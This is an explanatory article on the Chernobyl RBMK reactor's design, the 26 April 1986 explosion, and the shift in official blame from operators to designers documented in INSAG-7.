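# Chernobyl and its ignored warnings as a comparison for handling dangerous technology

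## How did the Chernobyl reactor work, and who was responsible for it?

The Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in the north of Soviet Ukraine, had four reactors of a Soviet type called the RBMK. The fourth exploded on 26 April 1986, in the most serious accident in the history of nuclear power. Engineers inside the Soviet nuclear industry had reported several of the faults behind the explosion years earlier. Writers on other technologies, most often artificial intelligence, have since used the accident as a comparison. Understanding the warnings and the comparison requires a little reactor physics and some knowledge of how the Soviet state divided the work of designing, running and inspecting its reactors.

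### The chain reaction and the limit of control

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases an average of 2.45 more neutrons, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Physics of Uranium and Nuclear Energy*. Some escape, and other materials absorb some. Power holds steady if exactly one neutron from each fission goes on to split another nucleus. Engineers use k for the number of neutrons from each fission that do this, and define reactivity, the distance from the steady state, as (k − 1)/k. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

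How quickly a reactor's power rises at a k of 1.0005 depends on how fast one generation of neutrons follows another. A worked example in Canadian training slides at nuceng.ca (2004) starts with a neutron lifetime of one thousandth of a second. Ten seconds then contain 10,000 generations, and 1.0005 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 150. Nobody could run a power station in which such a small excess raised the power 150-fold in ten seconds.

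Reactors can be controlled because a small share of their neutrons arrive late. More than 99 per cent, called prompt neutrons, appear at the instant of fission. The rest are released afterwards as fission fragments decay, with half-lives that range from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute, according to the US Department of Energy's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels* (1993). The delayed share of all neutrons, called beta (β), is 0.0065 for uranium-235 and only 0.0020 for plutonium-239, which builds up in the fuel as a reactor runs. Delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation time in the Canadian example to about a tenth of a second. With the same k of 1.0005, power now rises by only about 5 per cent in ten seconds, which leaves time to respond.

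Delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction's growth only while reactivity stays below one β. Below that value, prompt neutrons cannot quite sustain the reaction alone, so its growth depends on the delayed ones. At one β the prompt neutrons are enough, and the reactor is "prompt critical". The neutrons' behaviour does not change abruptly at exactly that value, and a reactor may be damaged just by coming near it. But according to the US Department of Energy's *Stable Period Equation* (1993), a prompt critical reactor's power could rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second. Large changes in reactivity are therefore easiest to judge in units of β.

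### The RBMK core

RBMK is the Russian abbreviation for "high-power channel reactor". In *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, Högselius and Klüppelberg trace the design to a pilot plant at Beloyarsk that started in 1964, and describe it as one of two standard Soviet power reactors. The other was the VVER, a pressurised-water design that needed large steel vessels, which Soviet factories struggled to produce. The first full-size RBMK started near Leningrad in 1973. By the end of 1985, fourteen were in service at five sites, according to the list in the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*.

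*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives the fullest account of the reactor's design. Specialists call it INSAG-7, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety advisory group that wrote it. Its annexes contain two Soviet studies from 1991, one by a commission of the state nuclear regulator under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, and the other by a working group that included the directors of the institutes that developed the reactor.

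The core was a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across, with 1,660 vertical pressure tubes through it. Each tube was 8 centimetres wide and held uranium fuel. Pumps drove water in at the bottom, the water boiled as it rose past the fuel, and the steam turned two turbines. At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, from which the turbines made about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The graphite was the moderator, which slowed the neutrons to speeds at which they readily split uranium-235. Since staff could isolate one tube at a time, they could change fuel without stopping the reactor.

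Unlike most Western plants, Chernobyl had no single strong building enclosing the whole reactor system. The core sat in its own sealed space under a steel cover plate, which weighed 2,000 tonnes according to INSAG-7 and 1,000 according to the World Nuclear Association. The space's pressure-relief pipes could handle steam from two broken tubes. If more broke at once, the pressure could lift the plate and tear the remaining tubes apart.

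Neutrons travel only a short way before something absorbs them, so in a core this large the chain reaction in one region had little effect on distant regions. The IAEA group wrote that operators had to manage the distribution of power "almost as if there were several independent reactors" in the core. Steinberg's commission cited calculations that a layer of the core 0.7 to 2 metres high, depending on its condition, could sustain a chain reaction by itself. Power could therefore rise near the bottom while it fell near the top, with little change in the total.

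Below a tenth of full power, where accurate readings mattered, the reactor's control system relied on detectors outside the core. These were all at mid-height, so the readings did not show whether the core was hot at the top or at the bottom. Operators worked largely from experience and might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

### Steam, xenon and the control rods

Water in an RBMK carried heat away and absorbed some of the neutrons. When water boils, the steam bubbles, which engineers call voids, absorb far fewer. In most Western reactors the water is also the moderator, so losing it slows the chain reaction. In an RBMK the graphite kept moderating while the water that absorbed neutrons turned to steam. More steam could then increase reactivity and power, which would produce still more steam.

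The void coefficient measures how much reactivity changes as steam replaces water. It is one part of the power coefficient, which also includes opposing effects, such as the heating of the fuel. In normal operation, these effects kept an RBMK's overall response to a quick rise in power negative, but a large enough void coefficient outweighed them and made the response positive.

The operators controlled the reactor mainly with 211 rods containing boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Most rods entered the core from above, and 24 shorter ones entered from below. Operators used them to set the power, even it out across the core, and stop the reactor in an emergency. They also adjusted the rods to compensate for xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, they destroy less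 of it, while radioactive iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into more. Xenon then accumulates for hours and lowers the power further, so operators who want to keep the reactor running have to pull rods out.

The operating reactivity margin, or ORM, is the reactivity that the control rods are holding down at a given moment, counted in equivalent standard rods. A margin of 15 can mean 15 rods fully inserted or a larger number partly inserted. The rules at Chernobyl called for a margin of 26 to 30 at full power. The staff needed the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor below 26, and at 15 they had to shut it down at once.

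Operators knew that a low operating reactivity margin (ORM), meaning too few control rods in the core, would leave them unable to keep the power evenly spread. The IAEA group concluded that they did not know a low margin also made the void coefficient worse. With fewer rods in the core, the water absorbed a larger share of the neutrons, so losing water added more reactivity. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. The designers had not connected the value to an alarm or an automatic shutdown.

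An emergency shutdown, or scram, drove all the rods into the core together. An operator could order it by pressing a button marked AZ-5 (EPS-5 in INSAG-7). The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second through narrow, water-filled channels and took 18 seconds to insert fully from their top position. Rods starting from that position also first added reactivity low in the core, a fault that engineers call the positive scram effect.

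### The void coefficient on paper and in service

According to INSAG-7, the design documents gave the RBMK a negative void coefficient, both with new fuel and in steady running. This was correct for new fuel. A fresh core has excess reactivity, so the builders placed about 240 extra absorbers in it, and with so many absorbers besides the water, losing water did little harm. Staff removed the extra absorbers as the fuel burned. Physicists measured the results from 1973 onwards, and Steinberg's commission collected the figures.

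| Reactor | Void coefficient early on (extra absorbers in core) | Void coefficient later (extra absorbers in core) |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22 β (211) | +5.1 β (32) |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16 β (215) | +4.9 β (39) |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38 β (179) | +5.3 β (40) |

Unit 4 at Chernobyl ran from the start on slightly richer fuel, meant to make the reactor more stable. In measurements, the void coefficient still approached +5 β once such fuel had burned as much as unit 4's had by April 1986, when only one extra absorber remained in its core. Calculations made after the accident gave a similar result, with the loss of all water from such a core adding between 4 and 5 β of reactivity. All the measurements came from reactors at more than half power, and the commission could find no experiments or calculations for lower levels.

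The commission's account of what the designers expected differs somewhat from INSAG-7's. The commission found that the designers had foreseen a strongly positive coefficient in a well-used core and had accepted it because burning fuel for longer made the electricity cheaper. On this account, they misjudged the worst case. They calculated that reactivity would rise to +2 β as the water thinned out, then drop below zero as the tubes emptied, shutting the reactor down. They therefore did not examine how to stop a reactor that was losing its coolant. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 put the end point at +5 β instead. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on normal operation, but on both, the design papers did not indicate that an RBMK without water would go out of control.

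Loss of water could add four or five times the reactivity needed to make a reactor prompt critical. In that state, power multiplies within a second, but the shutdown system needed eighteen seconds.

### Who designed, ran and inspected it

A government decree of 29 September 1966 launched the RBMK programme and split the work between two ministries. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, took charge of the reactor's research, design, fuel and start-up. It was also responsible for making each reactor's characteristics match the design, but it did not do this for the void coefficient. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry had its own closed cities and an "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition", which he thought had led to arrogance.

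Two institutes under this ministry were responsible for the RBMK. NIKIET, a design institute in Moscow, was the Chief Design Engineer, and the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading centre of nuclear physics, was the Scientific Manager. NIKIET drew up the technical design for the Leningrad plant, and the ministry's own scientific council approved it in October 1967. Nobody redeveloped or revised the design for later reactors.

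The Ministry of Power, which also ran the country's coal and hydroelectric stations, built and operated the nuclear plants. One of its institutes, Gidroproekt, designed the Chernobyl station around the reactor it was given. The plant's managers and operators worked for the ministry. Wellerstein (2017), reviewing Sonja Schmid's history of the Soviet nuclear industry, *Producing Power*, notes that operators had enormous responsibility, but the state did not trust them with every detail of how the reactors worked because some of those details were military secrets.

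A state committee supervised nuclear safety, but until 1984 it was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the same ministry to which NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute belonged. The two institutes approved the safety report for units 3 and 4. In 1975 it went to three supervisory bodies, including that division, and all three passed it. The rules required the report to list every departure from the safety regulations. It listed none, although Steinberg's commission later found that the design had broken nine articles of the nuclear safety rules. The IAEA group judged that the regulator had been ineffective at analysing designs and enforcing its own rules.

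Each organisation was responsible for its own share of the work, but none was responsible for the safety of a running plant. A plant needed clearance for any major decision from the Chief Design Engineer, the Scientific Manager, Gidroproekt and the regulator, yet of these only the regulator bore any responsibility for the outcome. The commission wrote that this resulted in "dangerous facilities for which no one is responsible". The designers' own working group conceded the main points about the physics, which matters because Steinberg had been an operator and his commission might be expected to be hard on the designers. The group listed among the RBMK's drawbacks a shifting void coefficient and an emergency system that was too slow and could add reactivity when the margin was low.

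On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff of unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could keep powering the cooling pumps as it coasted to a stop. They had brought the reactor to low power and withdrawn nearly all its control rods. At about 1.23 a.m. the power surged out of control, steam burst the pressure tubes and threw off the reactor's cover plate, and the wrecked core began to release radioactive material that spread across Europe.

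## What destroyed reactor 4 on 26 April 1986?

The staff of unit 4 were testing a safety feature when the reactor exploded. A nuclear power station needs electricity to pump cooling water through its reactor, and if it loses its outside supply, its backup diesel generators take time to start. NIKIET, the institute that designed the RBMK reactor, had proposed powering some of the pumps during that delay with the station's own turbines, which keep spinning for a while after their steam stops and can still drive their generators as they slow. The designers relied on this "rundown" in their plan for the worst accident they considered, a broken main cooling pipe and a complete loss of power.

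Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 before anyone had shown that rundown worked there. In earlier tests at the plant the voltage had dropped too quickly, and by 1986 engineers had new voltage regulators to try, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They planned to test them during a maintenance shutdown due on 25 April. They would reduce the reactor's power to between 700 and 1,000 megawatts of heat (MW(th)), less than a third of full power, and then cut off the steam to turbine 8. The slowing turbine would power four of the eight main pumps while the station's outside supply powered the other four.

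The plant treated this as an electrical test. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the team running it did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for reactor safety, and nobody alerted the operators to the nuclear risks. Steinberg's commission found nothing wrong with the test programme itself, but blamed its writers' ignorance of how an RBMK would behave in the conditions the test would create.

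### A day at half power

At 01:06 on 25 April the operators began to reduce power, with an operating reactivity margin (ORM) of 31 rods. By 03:47 the reactor was at 1,600 MW(th), half its full power. Xenon then accumulated in the fuel and the margin shrank. At 07:10 the calculated margin was 13.2 rods, below the minimum of 15. The calculation was doubtful because the computer program had left out 12 automatic rods, as the engineer at the controls noted in his log. The reactor kept running, and the margin recovered to 16.8 rods by 15:20 and to 26 by 23:10.

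At 14:00 the staff closed the valves of the emergency core cooling system so that it would not push water into the circuit during the test. At the same hour the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked the station to keep supplying power. The staff postponed the test and kept the reactor at half power for nine more hours with the emergency cooling still blocked. (INSAG-7 gives about 11 hours, but that is closer to the whole time from the closing of the valves to the explosion.) Steinberg's commission concluded that the blocked cooling had no effect on the accident, because no signal that would have started the system ever came. But the delay moved the test from the day shift to the night shift.

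### The fall to 30 megawatts

The operators resumed reducing power at 23:10. At 00:05 the reactor passed 720 MW(th), roughly the level planned for the test, and the operators kept lowering the power. At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW(th), the operator switched from the local control system, which used detectors inside the core, to one that regulated the reactor as a whole. During the switch the power collapsed to 30 MW(th), and the instrument that recorded neutrons read zero for about five minutes.

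Nobody has established why the power fell. INSAG-1, the IAEA group's first report, had attributed it to operator error. Steinberg's commission could not identify the cause, and Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who decided the power level for the test, told the IAEA group that the control system had not worked properly. The commission thought the fall and the later increase in power were largely to blame for the scale of the disaster.

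Three things held the power down after 00:28. Xenon was accumulating again, the graphite was cooling, which lowers reactivity in an RBMK, and the core contained less steam, so more water absorbed neutrons. The operators kept withdrawing control rods to compensate. By about 01:00 they had the reactor steady at 200 MW(th), 6 per cent of full power, and could not raise it further. Dyatlov chose to run the test at that power. The commission wrote that the accident might not have happened at the planned 700 MW(th), though it knew of no studies that had checked this.

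At 01:03 and 01:07 the staff started the seventh and eighth main pumps, as the test programme required. The faster flow swept steam out of the core, and the extra water absorbed still more neutrons, so still more rods had to come out. The faster flow also left the water entering the core very close to boiling. Most of that water has just separated from the steam in large drums above the reactor and is already at boiling point. The rest is cooler feedwater returning from the turbines. A reactor at 6 per cent of full power makes little steam, which means that little feedwater comes back to cool the mixture.

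The operators raised the feedwater flow at 01:06 to restore the water level in the drums, then cut it sharply at 01:09. The water at the pump inlets reached 280.8°C on one side of the reactor and 283.2°C on the other. In normal operation, water enters the core at 270°C. By the time of the test, the water at the inlets was about three degrees short of boiling. The core was full of water with hardly any steam, and a small rise in power could produce a great deal of steam, especially near the bottom.

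At 01:22:30 the station's computer stored a set of readings. Engineers at Smolensk, another RBMK plant, later used them to calculate that the margin had been about 8 rods, a figure the operators never saw.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | Staff cut off steam to turbine 8, and four of the eight pumps start to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses AZ-5, and the rods start to move into the core |
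| 01:23:43 | Alarms sound for high power and for a fast rise in power, which has passed 530 MW(th) |
| 01:23:46 | The four slowing pumps lose their electrical supply |
| 01:23:47 | Pressure and water level jump in the steam drums, and flow from the other four pumps drops by 40 per cent |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm for pressure around the core indicates a broken tube, and the rod drives lose power |
| 01:24 | The engineer's log records "severe shocks" and rods stuck partway down |

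During the first 36 seconds of the test, flow through the core fell by 10 to 15 per cent, about as expected, and Steinberg's commission found no reading that called for anyone to intervene. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov, quoted by the World Nuclear Association, said the work had finished and the staff wanted to shut the reactor down.

### How a shutdown could add reactivity

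Most of the control rods had a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called the displacer, hanging on a connecting link below the neutron absorber. The absorber was 5 metres of boron carbide in the most common version. When an operator withdrew it, the displacer took the place of water that would otherwise have filled the channel. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so moving the absorber in or out changed the reactivity more, which made each rod a stronger control.

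The problem was the lengths of the absorber and the graphite displacer. When an operator fully raised a rod, the absorber sat just above the 7-metre core and the displacer hung in the middle of it, with 1.25 metres of water above the graphite and 1.25 metres below. In the designers' first draft, from 1965, each part was long enough to cover the whole core, but later versions shortened both.

When a scram drove such a rod down, its absorber moved into the upper column of water at the top of the core. This reduced reactivity only slightly at first, because few neutrons reach the edge of a core and the water there had already been absorbing some of them. At the same time, the graphite displacer pushed out the lower column of water at the bottom of the core. Graphite barely absorbs neutrons, so replacing the water with it strengthened the chain reaction there. At 0.4 metres a second, the displacer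 took about three seconds to reach the bottom of the core. After that, the rod's movement could only reduce reactivity, but the absorber had covered just 1.25 of the 7 metres, and the full journey took 18 seconds.

How much this mattered depended on where the neutrons were. If most are at mid-height, a change in the lowest metre or so has little effect. In unit 4 that night, xenon had built up most in the middle of the core and suppressed the reaction there, leaving two humps of power, a larger one near the top and a smaller one near the bottom. Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, calculated a figure for neutron migration in the RBMK that corresponds to about 14 centimetres, a fiftieth of the core's height, so the two humps were almost separate reactors, one above the other.

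The rods' absorbers slowed the reaction in the upper part of the core while their displacers sped it up in the lower part. Steinberg's commission compared this effect to a rocker. According to post-accident calculations, practically all the power was in the bottom 2 metres of the core within seconds, where the water was also closest to boiling.

Mercier and colleagues tested the mechanism with a program that follows individual simulated neutrons. They modelled a block of nine channels, seven with fuel and two with control rods, and compared the rods at their top position with the rods at the first stage of insertion. Without xenon, inserting the rods lowered the multiplication of neutrons by 0.34 per cent. With xenon in the upper half of the block, the same movement raised it by 0.40 per cent, which is about 0.6 β for uranium-235 and a larger multiple of β for fuel that contains plutonium.

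The sign of the result is more reliable than its size. Two of the model's nine channels held control rods, compared with about one in nine in the real core, so the model had roughly twice the true density of rods. It also placed the xenon in the upper half, whereas the Soviet reconstruction placed it mainly in the middle, with the larger power peak above it. A strong reaction at the top would have given the descending absorbers more to suppress.

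### What the margin did to the brakes

A partly inserted rod does not have this fault. At a depth of 1.4 metres, its displacer has pushed the water out of the bottom of the core, and the tip of its absorber is where neutrons are plentiful. Inserting it further reduces reactivity at once. The effect of a scram therefore depended on how many rods were partway in and how many were at the top, which the ORM roughly measured.

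Calculations that NIKIET made after the accident, which Steinberg's commission cited in Annex I of INSAG-7, show how quickly the protection disappeared.

| ORM (equivalent rods) | Effect of a scram |
|---|---|
| 30, for example about 100 rods at a depth of 1.4 metres | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| 15, the minimum allowed | Reduction of less than one β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

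Steam could add far more reactivity than these amounts, up to the 4 or 5 β from losing all the water. If the effect grew in proportion to the steam, extra steam in 20 to 25 per cent of the coolant's volume would add 1 β. With a margin of 15, the permitted minimum, that much steam would have more than cancelled the reactivity the rods removed in six seconds. With a margin of 7, the rods and the steam would both have raised the power for eight seconds. Unit 4's margin was about 8, and the alarm for a broken tube came nine seconds after the button was pressed.

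A reactor could therefore meet the rule and still have very little ability to reduce its power quickly. The number also didn't show how the rods were arranged. A few rods fully inserted and all the others at the top could add up to 15, and the IAEA group found that the staff apparently thought any such arrangement was safe. The group added that the rod positions that night would have compromised the emergency protection even without the positive scram effect, because absorbers starting at the edge of a core take too long to reach the neutrons.

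An RBMK could also reach this condition without an unusual test. The commission described a reactor running at full power with a permitted margin of 26. If its automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 MW(th), as it would after some equipment failures, xenon could reduce the margin to below 15 in about an hour. Any automatic or manual shutdown after that could have led to much the same events.

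### From a surge to an explosion

According to the commission, in the final seconds power in a few fuel channels near the bottom of the core rose much faster than the average, heating the fuel faster than the water could cool it. Japanese experiments on somewhat different fuel indicated how it would break up. Fuel elements began to disintegrate at 220 calories of heat per gram of uranium dioxide, ruptured at 285, and burst into small fragments at 320.

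Hot fragments hit water and produced a burst of steam, which broke the pressure tubes. The commission thought that severe damage to three or four fuel assemblies was enough to destroy the whole reactor. Steam from their tubes partly lifted the cover plate, and this jammed the control rods about halfway down. The broken tubes also caused the cooling circuit to lose pressure. Because the water was close to boiling, the drop in pressure made steam form throughout the core, and the void coefficient took full effect.

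Estimates of the reactor's peak power range from 140 to 400 times full power, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reaction stopped mainly because the surge broke the core apart, shattering the fuel and blowing about 30 per cent of it into the space below. Witnesses heard two explosions, two or three seconds apart. The first was the burst of steam, and the second was probably hydrogen, which forms when steam reacts with the hot zirconium of the tubes and fuel cladding.

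### What set it off

Specialists broadly agree that steam and the void coefficient made the surge so violent, but they disagree about what first raised the power. The IAEA group thought the slowing pumps had probably added some reactivity by letting more steam form, and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor".

Much of the case for the rods comes from ruling out other explanations. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute checked the recorded data against 13 explanations, including sabotage, hydrogen explosions, burst pipes and a faulty automatic controller. All except the rods conflicted with the data. The finding carries some weight because the institute was the RBMK's Scientific Manager and had little to gain from blaming the design.

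The timing also fits, since the alarms came three seconds after the operator pressed the button and there was no sign of trouble before then. But the evidence that the reactor was steady is indirect. The diagnostic record did not include power, so Steinberg's commission relied on a controller signal. While that signal was on, the automatic rods could not move into the core, as they would have done to counter a rise in power. The signal ended at 01:23:30, ten seconds before the operator pressed AZ-5.

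The slowing pumps alone seem too weak a cause. Soviet and American calculations both found that the steam produced as the pumps slowed added negligible reactivity, which the emergency rods could have offset by moving up to 1.4 metres into the core. In late 1986, some Western analysts could not reproduce the surge that Soviet scientists had described, because the two humps of power lay near the top and bottom of the core, where fuel is less used and so has a smaller void coefficient. They therefore proposed a second mechanism, the positive scram effect.

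A sudden loss of flow would have been more dangerous. When water is so close to boiling, bubbles can form inside a pump and stop it working, a process called cavitation. The pumps' designers later calculated that unit 4's pumps came closest to cavitation at 01:23:00, some 40 seconds before the surge, but still had a safety margin. Mercier and colleagues suggest that a sudden stop of the four pumps may have started the accident. This fits poorly with the record, in which those pumps slowed gradually and lost their supply only at 01:23:46, three seconds after the first alarms.

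The commission accepted that a leak more than 300 millimetres wide could have caused an equally serious accident. It rejected this as the cause because the pressure and water level in the steam drums would have behaved differently, and because inspections in later years found no damage to the circuit that could have preceded the explosion. Those inspections are weaker evidence against a break in a single tube or weld near the core's inlet, which the IAEA group also listed as a possible trigger, because the explosion would have destroyed most traces of it. Such a break could have let water flash to steam in one place and spread the reaction outwards.

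NIKIET made the most detailed case that the rods were not the sole cause. It agreed that they had shifted the power downwards, but calculated that the local surges were too small to damage the fuel. It argued that something else must have contributed, such as steam entering the core from below, a small leak, or a safety valve that opened briefly. NIKIET had designed the rods, so it had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Steinberg's commission rejected the conclusion because the institute could not guarantee that its calculation methods were accurate and reliable. The commission also noted that in four years nobody had published quantitative proof of any such event.

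The commission's preferred calculation was sensitive to the initial distribution of power. Varying that distribution by 20 per cent changed the total power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its starting value, and the number of fuel assemblies heated to the point of destruction from 5 to 40.

The designers' working group compared three independent models in Annex II of INSAG-7. In all three, reactivity dipped for one second after the scram and then rose as the power moved to the bottom of the core. Power peaked at 3.5 times its starting level in NIKIET's model, about 9 times in the model from the institute for nuclear plant operation, and about 80 times in the Kurchatov Institute's. From a starting power of 200 MW(th), the lowest peak would be 700 MW(th), which an intact reactor handles easily, and the highest would be 16,000 MW(th), five times full power. None of the models reproduced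 the alarms at three seconds. They support the mechanism but do not prove that it was strong enough to destroy the reactor by itself.

Later studies have not closed that gap. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, by physicists at the Italian research agency ENEA, estimated how much reactivity came from steam and from the rods under various assumptions about the fuel and the rods' positions. Steam contributed the most. But its effect need not have come first, since a small increase in reactivity from the rods could have started the boiling.

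Mercier and colleagues tried to explain the three seconds between the button press and the power surge. In their account, the rods released enough energy in the water-filled tubes to send a shock wave along them, which broke half the tubes where they joined the steam drums. The water then flashed to steam within about a second, which drove the power up further because the reactor had a positive void coefficient. They calculated that fission released 165 gigajoules in this last stage, as much heat as the reactor produced in 52 seconds at full power. The whole sequence depends on their conjecture that the tubes broke.

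The IAEA group declined to choose between the explanations. Failing pumps, a broken channel or the control rods could each have caused this accident or one almost identical to it, so in its view it "does not really matter" which of them came last. This is a sound answer for deciding what to repair, because every candidate would have done its damage through the same void coefficient, and the fault in the rods needed correcting whether or not it contributed to the accident.

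The trigger matters more for judging what could still have saved the reactor. INSAG-1 had stated that an automatic shutdown, set to occur when the turbine valves closed, would have prevented the accident, but staff had disabled it at 00:43. If the rods were the trigger, that shutdown would have inserted the same rods, and disabling it only delayed the explosion by 39 seconds, according to the World Nuclear Association. Steinberg's commission thought that from about 00:30, almost an hour before the test began, nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, though it wanted more studies to confirm this.

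## Who was blamed, and how did the official explanation change?

Soviet leaders heard in private that both the operators and the designers were to blame. On 3 July 1986, about ten weeks after the explosion, Boris Shcherbina reported to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on the government investigation he had led. *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the National Security Archive's translation of the working notes, shows that he blamed crude violations of procedure by the staff and serious flaws in the reactor's design. He said that these causes were "not equivalent" and that the operators' mistakes were the key one.

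Shcherbina was frank about the design's flaws. The void coefficient was twice what the designers had projected, and the control rods could make matters worse as they started to enter the core. A group of experts had warned that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized". Shcherbina put the main responsibility on the plant's managers and the Ministry of Power, but he also blamed NIKIET, the Kurchatov Institute and the ministry above them. He proposed that the country plan no more RBMK stations.

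Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded the argument that followed in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986). Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for the designers, called the reactor good and the test idiotic. His deputy insisted that RBMKs were safe if staff strictly followed the regulations. Gorbachev replied that all the evidence collected so far showed these reactors should be banned. He and several others settled on the explanation that the staff had caused the accident and the design had determined its scale.

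Steinberg later remembered the Politburo's findings as mainly blaming the designers, but the notes do not quite support this, since Shcherbina blamed the operators first. Savranskaya (2020) summarises the findings more accurately in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, saying that the leaders knew by July 1986 that the reactor's design was at fault as well as the staff.

The public was told less. *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, a newspaper report from that July in Papers Past, described an official statement that gave no details of how the explosion happened. Soviet officials still maintained that reactors of this kind were safe, and one expert had said the country would keep building them.

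### What the Soviet delegation told Vienna

More than 500 experts from 62 countries attended an IAEA meeting on the accident in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. Valery Legasov, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, presented the Soviet account. In July he had told the Politburo that the reactor failed the most important safety requirements. But the delegation's report in Vienna gave the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff, as quoted in Malko's *The Chernobyl Reactor*.

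The delegation explained the positive void coefficient and the reactor's instability at low power. The Los Angeles Times reported that month, in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, that specialists had noticed the admission. But the delegation left out the positive scram effect. Shcherbina had told the Politburo about the rods seven weeks earlier, and the Kurchatov Institute, which prepared the Vienna report, had already concluded that the rods were the only explanation that fitted the data.

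Nobody has fully explained the omission. At the July session, the minister of power pointed out that foreign specialists were already modelling the accident and asked whether the Soviet side should "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev said they should tell the agency honestly what had happened. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International some thirty years after INSAG-7, Steinberg said he still did not know why the world had been given a different account. He assumed that the designers' ministry had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation, but offered no document to support this.

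The IAEA's safety advisory group wrote its own report, INSAG-1, in the week after the meeting, and the agency sent it to member states as the *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group concluded that errors and violations were the major factors, and that a "series of wilful violations of procedure", combined with the reactor's behaviour at low power, had led to the disaster. It also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

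The warning was justified. The group had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop another. It had no evidence to judge whether the plant's rules suited the reactor, and it took at least one supposed rule from what Soviet experts said that week. Dyatlov later complained that the group's members had never seen the documents they accused people of violating.

In July 1987 a Soviet court in the town of Chernobyl convicted five members of the plant's staff and an inspector from the state nuclear regulator. None of the reactor's designers stood trial. Plant director Viktor Bryukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and Dyatlov were each sentenced to ten years. Dyatlov had suffered burns over 35 per cent of his body and a radiation dose of about 600 rem, which is often fatal. He had been in prison since December 1986 and was released in October 1990 because of his health.

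### The regulator reopens the case

The official account began to weaken abroad. After Western analysts proposed the positive scram effect, Soviet experts acknowledged it at another IAEA conference in Vienna in 1987, but they still blamed the accident on the operators' violations.

Inside the Soviet Union, the challenge came from the state nuclear regulator. Alexander Yadrikhinsky, one of its inspectors, argued in a 1989 study that the root cause was the designers' flagrant violation of nuclear safety rules, and he identified the fault in the control rods. Steinberg, who had joined the regulator after working to restart Chernobyl's surviving reactors, told its chairman that year that he and his colleagues had also found evidence against the Vienna account. The chairman agreed to an investigation but warned that it could have serious political consequences and had to rest only on verified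 information. The investigating commission started work in February 1990.

According to Steinberg, the managers of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give the commission the recorded reactor data and the operators' logs. The commission got them from the evidence in the criminal case, which a deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let its members use. The evidence was contaminated with radioactive material and kept in a separate room.

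Steinberg, a former chief engineer of Chernobyl, had an obvious reason to defend its staff. But he said that specialists in the designers' own ministry had produced most of the critical calculations, some at his request, and that experts at another of the ministry's institutes had reviewed the commission's work. In its summary, printed in Annex I of INSAG-7, the commission still attributed the start of the accident to the operators' errors and its disastrous scale to the design.

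The commission argued more broadly that blaming this particular staff explained very little. Soviet psychologists had studied the Chernobyl personnel before and after the accident and found a typical, mature group, "no better, but no worse" than the staff of other nuclear plants. The commission reasoned that if ordinary operators could destroy the reactor, investigators had to ask which dangers the designers had left them to prevent. It found that the designers had repeatedly given operators jobs that an automatic system could have done, assuming that people would be completely reliable.

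### The charges and the verdicts

The IAEA group accepted much of this in INSAG-7, which the agency published in November 1992 with both Soviet studies attached. The table compares six of the charges in INSAG-1 with the group's later verdicts.

| What the staff were said to have done | Charge in 1986 | Verdict in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the emergency cooling system | Violated a safety principle, without affecting the explosion | The rules allowed it with the chief engineer's approval, which he had given. It had no effect on the accident, but leaving the system off for hours showed a poor safety culture |
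| Ran the reactor below 700 MW(th) | Broke a ban on continuous operation at that level | There was no such ban, though there should have been |
| Ran all eight main pumps | Exceeded approved flow rates and made cooling harder to control | No document forbade using eight pumps, but the flow through some of them was above the limit |
| Switched off the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | Removed a protection that would have saved the reactor | The rules required this at such low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
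| Switched off the shutdowns linked to the steam drums | Seriously violated normal procedure | Protection against low water stayed on, but at the lower of two settings. This was a technical violation that did not affect the accident |
| Let the ORM fall below the minimum | Violated the required margin | This was a real violation, and more dangerous than the group had understood in 1986 |

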